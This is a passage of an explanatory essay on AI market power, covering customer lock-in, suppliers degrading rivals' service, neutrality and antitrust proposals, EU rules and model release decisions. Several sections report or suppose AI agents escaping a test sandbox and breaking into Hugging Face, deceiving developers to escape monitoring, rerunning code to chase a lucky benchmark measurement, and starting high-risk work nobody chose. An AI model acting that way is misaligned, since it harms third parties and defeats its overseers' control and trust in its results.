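Even if models stay interchangeable, suppliers can make the products around them hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapur describe several ways to do so, most of them familiar from business software. A supplier can offer discounts for multi-year contracts. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that customers already pay for, so it seems to cost nothing extra. Employees may get used to one supplier's tools and lose practice at doing the work unaided. Some people become attached to a model's personality, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after its users protested. Customers also tend to stay with a name they trust when quality is hard to judge even afterwards, as with legal advice.

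Narayanan and Kapur worry most about an agent that holds an organisation's working knowledge. They think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first major product designed to function like a digital worker rather than a tool. Suppose such an agent spends two years with a company's purchasing department. It learns which vendors deliver late and which manager must approve an unusual order. Some of this knowledge ends up in the agent's memory, and some in the instructions and connections the company has built around it. Meanwhile, some employees who knew these things leave.

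A competitor's agent might be just as capable, but it would start without the first agent's knowledge of the company. Narayanan and Kapur warn that the first agent could become a digital employee that "effectively cannot be fired", unless the company can transfer what the agent has learned. Unwritten knowledge currently protects customers and independent developers from model suppliers, because a general model lacks it, but it will protect a supplier from competitors once that supplier's agent has learned it.

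This kind of lock-in raises the maximum price a supplier can charge. Suppose an agent saves a company $10 million a year. The company could instead use an open-weight agent that costs $1 million a year to run and saves $9 million, for a net gain of $8 million. If switching were free, the supplier could charge at most $2 million a year. If switching cost $6 million, spread over three years, the alternative would be worth only $6 million a year, and the supplier could charge up to $4 million. If there were no alternative, the limit would be $10 million.

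Customers who expect lock-in can ask for concessions at the start. Suppliers competing for the same company might offer low prices or free engineering in the first year, giving back part of what they hope to earn later. Lock-in can therefore produce high margins on old customers without equally high profits overall. Customers who did not expect lock-in or were too small to bargain lose the most.

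*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that accounting rules make such early discounts easier to afford. A company that spreads the cost of a $30,000 chip over six years reports $5,000 a year. If the chip lasts only three years, the true cost is $10,000 a year, and the company looks more profitable than it is while it signs up customers. The paper's most likely scenario is that models will stop improving much but customers will stay because they have built their tests, security approvals and training around one supplier. Later evidence goes against at least part of this. Models have kept improving, and Nishball and colleagues report that rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rose 40 percent from their low point in October 2025, though chips may lose value faster once computing is no longer scarce.

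In late 2026, AI companies had mostly not yet locked in their customers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That is evidence of strong demand, but customers who spend more may still be free to leave. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has committed to buying large amounts of computing. By November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, most of it for computing and infrastructure. In June, *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) described business customers objecting to their bills, and one executive called the risk of their switching to cheaper models "existential".

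Agents could also make it easier to change suppliers. Much of the cost of changing comes from rewriting instructions, rebuilding connections and testing the results, and a competitor's agent can do a good deal of that work. It could even read the old agent's notes if the customer has kept them in its own files or its existing record systems.

### When a supplier gains by serving rivals worse

A supplier that sells both a model and an application can also strengthen its position by giving rival developers worse service. It can answer their requests more slowly, limit how much they use the model or withhold features, all without raising the price. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, the economist Gaston Besanson works out when this would pay. In his model, one supplier runs its own application and sells access to independent developers who compete with it. It serves them worse than it serves itself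 when

α · m · s_U · [(1 − s_U) + s] > p · ρ · η / q

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Share of an application's quality that comes from the model service, as opposed to the developer's own work | 0.6 |
| m | Supplier's profit margin on each sale of its own application | 1.43 |
| s_U | Market share of the supplier's application | 0.3 |
| s | Market share of each rival application | 0.1 |
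| p | Fee that each rival pays for access to the model | 0.5 |
| ρ | Probability that a rival enters the market as the supplier's customer | 0.8 |
| q | Quality of the service that rivals receive, from 0 to 1 | 0.8 |
| η | Percentage change in ρ when q changes by 1 percent | 0.5 or 0.2 |

The left side measures what the supplier gains in its own application business by making its application better and a rival's worse. Both effects matter more when the model accounts for much of an application's quality (a high α) and each extra sale is very profitable (a high m). The right side measures the access fees that the supplier loses when worse service drives rivals away.

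With the values in the table, the left side is 0.6 × 1.43 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.206. If η is 0.5, the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.25. The supplier would lose more in fees than it would gain, so it does not degrade its rivals' service. If η is 0.2, the right side falls to 0.10, and degrading it becomes profitable. The two sides are equal when η is about 0.41.

This calculation holds q at 0.8, but in the full model the supplier chooses q. Suppose 0.8 is the supplier's best choice when η is 0.5, and market shares and ρ stay the same. If η then drops to 0.2, the supplier reduces its rivals' quality to about 0.49 and gives its own application a quality of 0.64.

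Lock-in lowers η. A developer that can switch suppliers in an afternoon will leave soon after the service gets worse, but one that has built its instructions, tests and tools around one model may tolerate a much larger decline before rebuilding them is worthwhile. Besanson therefore expects some suppliers to be "open early, closed late". They would treat developers well until those developers depended on them, then make the service worse up to the point where leaving becomes worthwhile. For example, if a developer could earn $5 million with another supplier but would have to spend $2 million on the move, its current supplier can degrade the service until the developer earns only about $3 million. Developers who fear this may never build the product, and Intel worked to calm that fear.

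The model's most important limitation is that it has only one supplier. Besanson argues that many developers depend on a single supplier in practice, even though three large ones compete, but acknowledges that routing software weakens this dependence. The model treats a rival that closes and a rival that switches suppliers as the same kind of loss. However, a developer that closes leaves its customers for others to win, while one that switches to an equally good AI model remains a competitor and stops paying the original supplier. Where developers can switch easily, the left side of the condition therefore overstates the gain from degradation.

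The model also simplifies the access fee by having rivals pay a fixed amount, whereas most real developers pay for each token. When a real supplier takes a user from a rival application, it loses the token sales it would have made to the rival for that user, which makes degradation less attractive.

Nobody has measured most of the numbers in the formula, either. Besanson's baseline sets p at 0.15, ρ at 0.5 and η at 0.5. With these values in the example, the right side is only about 0.05, and degradation is profitable even at the higher η. The formula shows which facts matter, but a regulator cannot yet use it to identify which companies are degrading their rivals' service. Besanson's ranking, which puts Google and OpenAI at the highest risk, depends on judgements about such numbers.

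Besanson found no public evidence by April 2026 that Anthropic had given Claude Code better service than competing tools. Developers had complained that Claude Opus 4.6 got worse before its successor came out, and Anthropic denied that it had deliberately moved computing power elsewhere. An ordinary shortage of computing power would have looked much the same from outside. Investigators could check whether a supplier favors its own product by sending identical requests through that product and through the supplier's API at the same times of day, then comparing speed and errors over several months. Until someone does this, it will be much harder to detect a supplier quietly giving competitors worse service than one openly cutting them off, as Anthropic did with Windsurf.

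### When suppliers would keep much of the value

The claim that suppliers keep little of the value would fail for AI if most customers went for years without a good alternative to their current supplier. In the market for models, this would probably require both that the leading models stay far ahead of open-weight ones at work customers care about and that training costs or a feedback loop reduce the number of leaders to one or two. A lone leader only slightly better than a free model cannot charge much more than the free model costs to run, and three leaders far ahead of everyone else could still undercut each other once they had enough computing power.

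The claim could also fail even if many models were equally good and token prices were close to cost, if suppliers' agents held working knowledge that customers could not move to a competitor. This seems the more likely way for it to fail, because no supplier would need to have the best model. Each could have market power over its own customers, as several business software companies do now. Whether this happens would depend on what customers agree to in the next few years, especially on whether they keep the agents' memory and instructions in a form that a competitor's agent can use.

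A shortage of computing power is a weaker basis for lasting profits. The shortage ends when enough data centres open, and until then chipmakers and data-centre owners can take some of the profit.

By late 2026 neither set of conditions held across the market. Coding came closest, because suppliers had their own large coding applications and could learn from how people used them. The claim is most likely to hold in businesses like machine-tool manufacturing, where customers keep their data private and can switch models without losing much.

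Suppliers could also become very rich while keeping only a small share of the value. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year and three suppliers split 5 percent of it equally as profit, each would earn about $167 billion. The other 95 percent would be spread over millions of customers, both firms and households, none of which could match a supplier's spending on computing, acquisitions or lobbying.

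## Do laws that separate a model from its uses still work?

Laws that separate a model from its uses still work fairly well when an outside company builds the application and a person decides how to use it. They work much less well when a supplier's own agent does the customer's whole job, or when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The separation matters to two kinds of rules. Access rules govern how a supplier treats the companies that build on its model, while rules on uses regulate what people do with a technology and mostly leave its maker alone.

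### The neutrality proposal

In a January 2026 report for Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali and Rajan proposed that model suppliers should be required to treat similarly situated customers alike in price, speed and quality of service. The comparison would include the supplier's own products. They based the main clause of their sample statute on the Communications Act of 1934, which forbids telephone carriers from discriminating unreasonably.

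The proposed statute would bind any company that offers a "foundation model" (a large general model) and anyone who owns or controls such a company. It sets no minimum size. Read literally, its definition of a foundation model could include a spam filter, so a legislature would have to narrow it. By contrast, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill that Congress did not pass, would have applied only to platforms that two federal agencies had designated.

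Suppliers could still charge more for faster service, but they could not reserve good terms for their friends. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software. Under the proposal, OpenAI could not give Harvey a lower price or an earlier version of a model than a comparable legal start-up because of that investment. The statute would also forbid suppliers to:

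- bundle access to a model with products that the model does not need;
- favour affiliated companies when computing is scarce;
- charge customers for switching models or using several at once;
- use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Suppliers would have to publish their prices, service policies and reasons for refusing customers. The statute does not cap the price of tokens.

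Many disputes would depend on how courts interpret "similarly situated". Ramzanali and Rajan think their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, which got less than five days' notice in 2025. Anthropic could argue that a company OpenAI is about to buy is in a different position from other coding start-ups. If a court agreed, suppliers could cut off any developer that a rival wanted to buy. If the court disagreed, a supplier might have to keep selling to a rival that was training on its model's output, because the sample statute has no exception for that.

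### Why antitrust law rarely forces a sale

Brookings expects little help from current US antitrust law, which often lets even a monopolist refuse to deal with its competitors. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon had allegedly been slow to give rivals the access to its local telephone network that telecommunications law required. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate antitrust law. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage investment, that judges are poorly placed to set prices and terms, and that negotiations between competitors can lead to collusion.

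The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that rival any tickets, even at full retail price. It had given up profitable sales, apparently to weaken a competitor. A model supplier that cut off a paying developer might look similar. But the developer would first have to show that the supplier had monopoly power or was dangerously close to getting it, and courts rarely find monopoly power in a market share below half. Menlo Ventures estimates that no model supplier has half the business market, though a16z estimates that OpenAI does. A developer that complained only of slow service would have a weaker case, because its complaint would resemble the one that failed in *Trinko*.

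Ramzanali and Rajan therefore think a new federal law would be the most direct solution. The Federal Trade Commission could try to write a similar rule under its existing powers, but suppliers would surely challenge it in court. States could also pass their own laws, as California did for net neutrality in 2018. In March 2026, Brookings thought Congress was unlikely to pass such a law in the current political climate.

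### Where Europe's rules stand

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 already contains access rules. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that provide services on a fixed list, such as search engines, operating systems and virtual assistants. Gatekeepers may not favour their own products in certain ways and must let rivals connect to some of their systems. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), published in April, named seven gatekeepers, including Google's parent company and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission decided not to amend the law.

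Generative AI is not on the Digital Markets Act's list of service categories. According to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, the law already covers AI that is an integral part of a designated service, such as a search engine. A separate AI product has to fit one of the existing categories, and the Commission is considering whether some products count as virtual assistants. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, points out that until a product fits a category, its supplier cannot become a gatekeeper because of its AI alone, however important the product becomes. A chatbot might count as a virtual assistant, but that category is a poor fit for an API through which developers buy tokens, the service Ramzanali and Rajan most want to regulate.

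The Commission has made more progress with the services around the models. It has required Google to let other companies' AI assistants work with Android and to give competitors access to its search data (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU competition chief promises more DMA and antitrust investigations*). In December 2026 it also designated Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, the first cloud services designated under the law. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* gives the companies six months to comply and says their large AI investments strengthen their position. Easier switching between clouds should help developers who run open-weight models on them, but it will not stop a model supplier from refusing to serve those developers.

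Another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), shows how hard it is to fit a general product into older categories. The DSA deals with risks such as illegal content. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the resulting duties, including risk assessments and independent audits, apply to ChatGPT's search function. But in one conversation, a user can ask ChatGPT to search for something and then write a program based on the results.

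### When the supplier's agent does the whole job

A neutrality rule is easiest to enforce when the supplier has a separate application that uses the model much as outsiders do. A regulator can then compare Claude Code's speed and usage limits with those of another coding tool. If the supplier sells a finished service, such as settling insurance claims, the regulator may have nothing to compare it with. The sample statute covers "customers", including any that the supplier owns or operates. An agent inside the supplier is not obviously a customer, since it isn't billed and may never use the public API. Ramzanali and Rajan clearly mean to cover a supplier's own uses, so better drafting could solve this part of the problem.

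Prices are harder to regulate, because a supplier can charge every developer the same price for tokens and still make an offer that none of them can match. Suppose an independent developer settles simple claims for an insurer. Each claim takes $4 of tokens and $1.50 of the developer's own software and staff time, so it must charge at least $5.50. The supplier's agent has the same other costs, but the tokens cost the supplier only $1 to produce, so it offers to settle claims for $5 each. It earns $2.50 a claim, slightly less than the $3 it would have made by selling the tokens, but it gains the insurer as a customer and its agent starts learning how the insurer works.

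A regulator could check whether the supplier's agent would still make money if it had to pay $4 for its tokens. Here it would lose 50 cents a claim. But if the supplier had trained its model together with the agent's tools, the agent might need only $3 worth of tokens, and it would pass the test with 50 cents to spare. The saving could be a real benefit of integration, or the supplier could be keeping a better way of using its model from outsiders. The regulator could not tell which from token prices alone. Antitrust law would not help much either, because the Supreme Court held in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) that a company with no antitrust duty to sell an input generally cannot be liable for squeezing its rivals' margins in this way.

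The ban on using developers' confidential information would also be too narrow. It would stop a supplier from studying a developer's claims software to copy it, but the supplier could still learn the same work by settling claims for insurers directly.

A legislature could require suppliers to sell outsiders the same model version, tools and memory functions that their own agents use, much as Computer II made telephone carriers sell transmission to their rivals. This would work as long as the parts could be separated. Where they can't, protecting the customer might work better, for example by giving an insurer the right to take an agent's instructions, memory and work records to a competitor. This right would apply even if there were no outside developer to compare with the supplier, but it would help little if no competitor's agent could use the records.

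### Objections to neutrality

A supplier sometimes has to cut off a dangerous customer quickly. The sample statute would let suppliers refuse companies controlled by foreign adversaries, prevent fraud and other malicious activity, and respond to security incidents. A broad exception of this kind lets a supplier present a commercial decision as a safety measure, while a narrow one could make suppliers hesitate when the danger is real. A supplier might also want to release a model that is very good at hacking to a few vetted security teams first, and a court could find that unequal access reasonable. Suppliers could make their decisions easier to check by publishing the criteria in advance and applying them to their own products. If a model is too dangerous for other companies' coding tools, the supplier should have to explain why it is safe in its own.

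A second worry is that neutrality would reduce investment. Brookings cites an estimate by J.P. Morgan that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10 percent on the infrastructure. Profits from applications could supply part of this. A neutrality rule would leave suppliers free to build applications and set their own token prices, so they would lose little beyond what they earn by handicapping rivals. The ban on bundles is more restrictive. It could stop Microsoft from including AI in its office software, and might apply to a subscription that combines a chatbot with a coding agent. The ban seems too broad, since many customers benefit from such combinations.

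Competition might also make the rule unnecessary, because developers who lose one supplier can usually find another. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that suppliers could take turns dominating, each for a few months after releasing a leading model, which they call "serial monopoly". A few months without the best model could put a start-up out of business if its customers notice the difference, but Ramp's figures suggest that many customers would manage well with a slightly weaker one. The case for neutrality is therefore strongest for developers who need the most capable models.

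Treating API customers neutrally would also leave companies with other sources of power. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that large technology companies can pick winners and losers through their control of computing, data and distribution as well as models.

### Motors and models

The argument for regulating uses instead of models became prominent in 2024, when California debated the bill SB 1047. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the bill would require developers of powerful models, and companies that supplied the computing to train them, to put safeguards in place against critical harms.

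The computer scientist Andrew Ng opposed the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He wrote that an electric motor is a technology, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Regulators can judge whether a blender is safe, and they can ban some kinds of weapon, but they can't judge a blender's safety by looking at its motor. Ng thought the same was true of AI, and objected that the bill could make developers liable if someone used their model to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. Nobody knew how to build a model that users could not turn to harmful ends. This was particularly difficult for developers of open-weight models, because anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safeguards.

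One reply is that the bill was much narrower than a law on all motors. Brookings pointed out, in answer to the bill's critics, that it covered only developers that trained models with very large and costly amounts of computing. Elon Musk, who supported the bill, compared AI with other risky products and technologies that governments regulate, according to Fortune (2024). Governments control explosives, for example, before anyone has chosen a use for them, because a few misuses can do great damage and the police may only learn of them afterwards. Whether a model is more like a motor or like explosives depends on what it can do, so the answer can differ between models.

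American product-liability law can also hold a component manufacturer, such as a motor maker, liable for a defective component or for a harmful design that it helped a customer produce. A model supplier whose engineers build a customer's claims agent is closer to a motor maker that helped design the customer's product than to one that only sold the motor.

The largest difference is that an agent can choose what to do, while a motor cannot. Someone who builds a guided bomb has picked both the goal and the means, but someone who gives an agent an ordinary goal may leave the means to the agent, which may choose badly. The supplier's training affects that choice, so it makes sense for the supplier to share responsibility for it. Ng's argument is still a good reason not to make suppliers liable for everything their customers deliberately do.

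California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. One of his objections was that it applied to the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

### The EU's separate duties for models and systems

The EU's AI Act regulates both models and their uses. It sets duties for suppliers of general-purpose models, which it defines by their ability to do a wide range of tasks competently, and separate duties for makers of AI systems, the products built on those models. Suppliers of general-purpose models must document how they made the model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Suppliers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Makers of systems for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, must manage risks, keep records and allow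 for human oversight.

| Duties | Date they begin to apply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that have their own safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

According to joiningdots' *Artificial general-purpose intelligence*, the model rules took effect broadly as planned, but policymakers postponed the high-risk rules because the necessary standards and testing bodies were not ready. The European Parliament and the Council endorsed the delay in June 2026. Regulating applications may be the better principle, as Ng argued, but Europe has taken longer to do that than to regulate models.

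Agents also make it harder to identify a system's uses. The AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, and a company that gives a general system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. That works when a manager decides to use the system to rank job applicants. But suppose the manager tells an office agent to fill a vacancy by June, and the agent decides to score the applications. The company now has a high-risk use that nobody there chose and perhaps nobody knows about. The supplier can say that it never intended its agent for recruitment. Requiring general agents to get approval before they begin work in a high-risk category would be a simple precaution, but the supplier would have to build that in.

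### An attack that no customer chose

A harmful use can arise without a customer, as happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models when agents running on them escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

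A rule against using AI for cyberattacks would have been hard to apply here because no customer had bought the models for this purpose and no application developer had built a hacking product. American computer-crime law mainly targets people who intentionally enter a system without permission, and an agent is not a legal person. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI had poor safeguards and oversight, not that it ordered the attack.

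Someone who shares Ng's view could answer that OpenAI was the user in this case, and is responsible just as a motor manufacturer would be for an accident on its own test bench. This is a fair answer, but the law then has to regulate a model's development, before there is an application to inspect. The EU's AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so its rules might not have covered the tests either.

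On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He asked the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major AI company had identified the same problem, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Nuisance law fits such a case because the state does not have to identify a user or an application, but the law gives developers little guidance on what to do before an accident.

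Newer state laws give developers more specific duties that apply whatever their customers do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects employees who report dangers, and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation can reach $1 million. Neither law makes a developer liable for everything customers do with its model, the outcome Ng most feared from SB 1047.

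Both laws depend on what counts as an incident. SB 53 includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks, but only if the attack could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Its loss-of-control category requires a death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could therefore go unreported under SB 53 if nobody was hurt and the developer judged that the agents had not deceived it in this way. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring a report whenever an agent enters another organisation's computers without permission, whatever the damage.

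## Would the owner of such a technology sell it or keep it?

An owner will usually sell the technology where customers can earn more from it than the owner can, and keep it where the reverse is true. Up to late 2026, AI companies had generally sold their best models to the public, though sometimes months after their own staff began using them. Most rules on fair access have little effect on this choice because they apply only once a supplier offers a model to someone.

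### Selling a unit or using it

A power company had almost no way to store electricity, so whatever it did not sell earned nothing. To make money by using the electricity instead of selling it, the company would have needed looms, weavers and someone who knew which cloth would sell.

The owner of an AI model has more choice than the owners of earlier general-purpose technologies, because the model can do part of its customers' work. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running each copy takes computing power. The owner can sell an hour of a chip's time to an insurer or use it for an application of its own, but not both.

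Suppose a unit of computing earns $10 in the owner's application and $14 in a specialist customer's. If the owner sells the unit for $12, each side gains $2, and any price between $10 and $14 benefits both. Now suppose agents learn to do most of the specialist's job, so that the unit earns $15 in the owner's application. The customer can pay at most $14, so the owner keeps the unit. The computing still goes to its most valuable use, but the specialist has lost its supplier.

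Better agents will often raise the customer's figure too. If the specialist could earn $19 with the same agents, the owner would still sell, at a higher price. In this example, the owner would stop selling only if autonomy added over $4 more to the owner's figure than to the customer's.

An owner may also refuse a sale because it would create a competitor. Suppose the owner can earn $10 by using a unit itself, and the unit is worth $14 to the specialist. If the specialist's product would take $5 of profit from the owner's other business, the owner would want at least $15 for the unit, so it would keep it. This is foreclosure, and *The Inference Bottleneck* counts restricted access to the best models as one possible form of it.

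### What pushes owners towards selling

The owner has much less reason to refuse to sell when other companies offer similar models. If one of them charges $12, the specialist will build its product anyway, and the owner will lose the $5 whether it sells or not. The owner then earns more by selling the unit for $12 than the $10 it would make by using the unit itself.

Competition can also favor keeping the technology. Once rivals push the price of a unit below $10, the owner earns more by using the unit than by selling it, provided that competition has not also reduced what the application earns. Narayanan and Kapur expect this pressure on prices to drive suppliers into applications.

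Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* bases the choice on the size of a company's lead. It says a company with a long lead should sell its models at a high markup, while companies that are roughly tied should sell products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead, as Big Technology thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, might do best to keep its newest model and build products that competitors cannot match with older ones. The advice for a long lead assumes that outsiders are still better at most uses. If the model could do their work equally well, a company would be most tempted to keep it when its lead was long, because customers would have no comparable alternative.

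Suppliers also need money quickly. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that AI companies have only a short time to recover their costs before a model falls behind and margins shrink. If a lead lasts four months, each week of delay uses up about 6 percent of it. Ball adds that investors in $100 billion data centres are counting on customers all over the world, not on a hundred approved companies. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and listed its shares in November. A company can also earn money from its own applications, but it has to build each one and find buyers for it, whereas selling tokens brings in revenue from thousands of trades at once.

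Customers' private knowledge is the third reason to sell. Part of the specialist's $14 comes from unwritten knowledge of its trade, which the owner can't get by buying more chips. The owner could hire the specialist's staff, buy the company or let its agents learn on the job, but it would have to do this separately in each trade. Owners will therefore probably reserve computing for themselves in some uses long before others. Software comes first because the owner's employees are specialists in it.

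### Why one big firm does not do everything

If agents did close the gap in one trade after another, a single company might end up operating in all of them. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh return to an old question in economics: why doesn't one big firm already carry out all production? Frank Knight observed in 1933 that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a reason to keep growing. Joan Robinson and Ronald Coase answered that coordination gets harder as a firm grows. Later economists added that knowledge is difficult to pass on and that employees have interests of their own.

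Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits seem to come from people. People can tell each other things only as fast as they can talk or write, and they know more than they can put into words. Most of them also dislike work, so somebody has to supervise them. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their owner can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. What an agent learns in one industry may also help it in another. A 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh suggests the change could be sudden. As holding many different skills in one firm gets cheaper, the economy in their model jumps from many specialised firms to a few large ones that each work in many industries.

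However, Coase compares the cost of organising a task inside the firm with the cost of buying it from outside, and agents could reduce both. Hadfield and Koh themselves expect agents to make it much cheaper to search markets and check prices. Suppose a firm can organise a task internally for $6 or arrange to buy it for $5. If agents cut each cost by $4, the firm still buys.

Agents also need more supervision than the argument assumes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes a case in which a user asked the model to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Copies of one agent are also likely to make the same mistakes, so a firm that uses them in twenty industries could have the same failure in all twenty.

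Hadfield and Koh point out that a large firm need not have market power, and that market power need not harm consumers. A firm in twenty industries might face a strong competitor in each.

The case for selling is weakest in industries that do not exist yet. If an owner's agents discover a new kind of product, there may be no specialist who could earn more from it than the owner, so the owner would by default keep the technology and use it. However, agents may not be able to find such industries, because they are still poor at inventing uses.

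### Models that companies held back

Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Anthropic delayed its first version of Claude by about six months. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company was unsure whether the model was safe and did not want to start a race. He thought the delay had real commercial consequences.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better-documented case. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of its behaviour. On April 7 the company announced it would give the model to selected partners but not to the public. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In a test on Firefox flaws, it produced 181 working attacks, while the previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic wanted the partners, who included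 Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said its scaling policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, did not require the restriction.

Anthropic charged its partners $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6, though it also gave away $100 million in credits. According to an Anthropic risk report, the company also used the model heavily itself for coding and generating data. Whatever the reason for the restriction, Anthropic's programmers had a model that most competing makers of coding tools could not buy.

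That advantage did not last long. According to mythos.one, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public on June 9. Outsiders had still waited 15 weeks from the start of internal use, a long time in an industry where leads last a few months.

People disagree about how much to believe Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Claude Mythos. The newsletter BEP Research argues that Anthropic was mainly short of hardware. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), Willison thought the caution was justified because maintainers of widely used software had started receiving large numbers of good AI-written security reports, though he also remarks that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. A hardware shortage may have contributed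 and would fit the high price, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic gave away so many tokens or chose partners whose software needed repair. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the attacks itself and chose not to.

Anthropic has since made restricted access a permanent way of selling. In October it set up three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). It offers its newest restricted model to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists at $40 per million output tokens, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is less than a third of what the April partners paid. A company trying to hoard the model probably wouldn't have cut the price so far, but Anthropic still chooses who may buy it.

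On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the company had delayed full internal deployment of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The second delay is evidence against a commercial motive, since a company that wanted to keep its best model for itself would have no reason to limit its own employees' access. He made the announcement less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, when lost sales would have been especially unwelcome.

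The public can also see some results from unreleased models. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics. An internal model found the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Anthropic gave this result away, but if the same model had produced a better chip design or trading strategy, the company could have kept it. Such results show that companies have stronger models than they sell, but not that they are hoarding them, because every developer has to test a model before releasing it.

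### Lambert's forecast

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted in June 2026 that leading suppliers would let their API businesses decline. He expects suppliers to put their best models in their own products before offering them through the API, because they will want to save scarce computing for themselves, concentrate on uses with higher margins, and prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on the outputs of a better one. He expects these effects to be clear in five to ten years and thinks cheap investment money and the shortage of computing will obscure them until then.

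The first reason to keep the technology is that the owner has a better use for the unit than its customers do, as in the $15 case. A separate reason is distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the outputs of the owner's model. If each sale helps a competitor catch up this way, the owner may keep a model even when a customer would earn more from it than the owner would.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has rejected the idea of keeping the best models private. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said in an interview quoted by Big Technology. Financial pressure could lead a company to change its policy, so release dates would be more useful evidence. If Claude Code and ChatGPT regularly offered new models months before API customers could buy them, and no safety problem explained the gap, that would support Lambert's view. The restrictions of 2026 don't fit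 this pattern well, because their stated reasons concerned misuse and Anthropic limited access by customer and purpose, not just by product.

Lambert thinks the suppliers will form a small group, like today's cloud companies, but will not control everything. He expects businesses built on open-weight models to be worth more in total, with the profit spread over many firms.

### When the application is AI research

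An owner has the strongest reason to keep a model for itself when the model is used for AI research. The owner already specializes in this work, so no customer has an obvious advantage, and the result is a better model that can help with the next round of research. Selling the model early also lets competitors use it for their own research. Contracts can forbid this but are hard to enforce, as Anthropic found when xAI used Claude through Cursor.

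Anthropic's scaling policy includes a threshold to watch for this feedback. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling the pace. Doubling each researcher's productivity would fall far short of that, because extra research effort brings diminishing returns. If progress rose with the square root of effort, for instance, a company would need four times the effort to double its pace.

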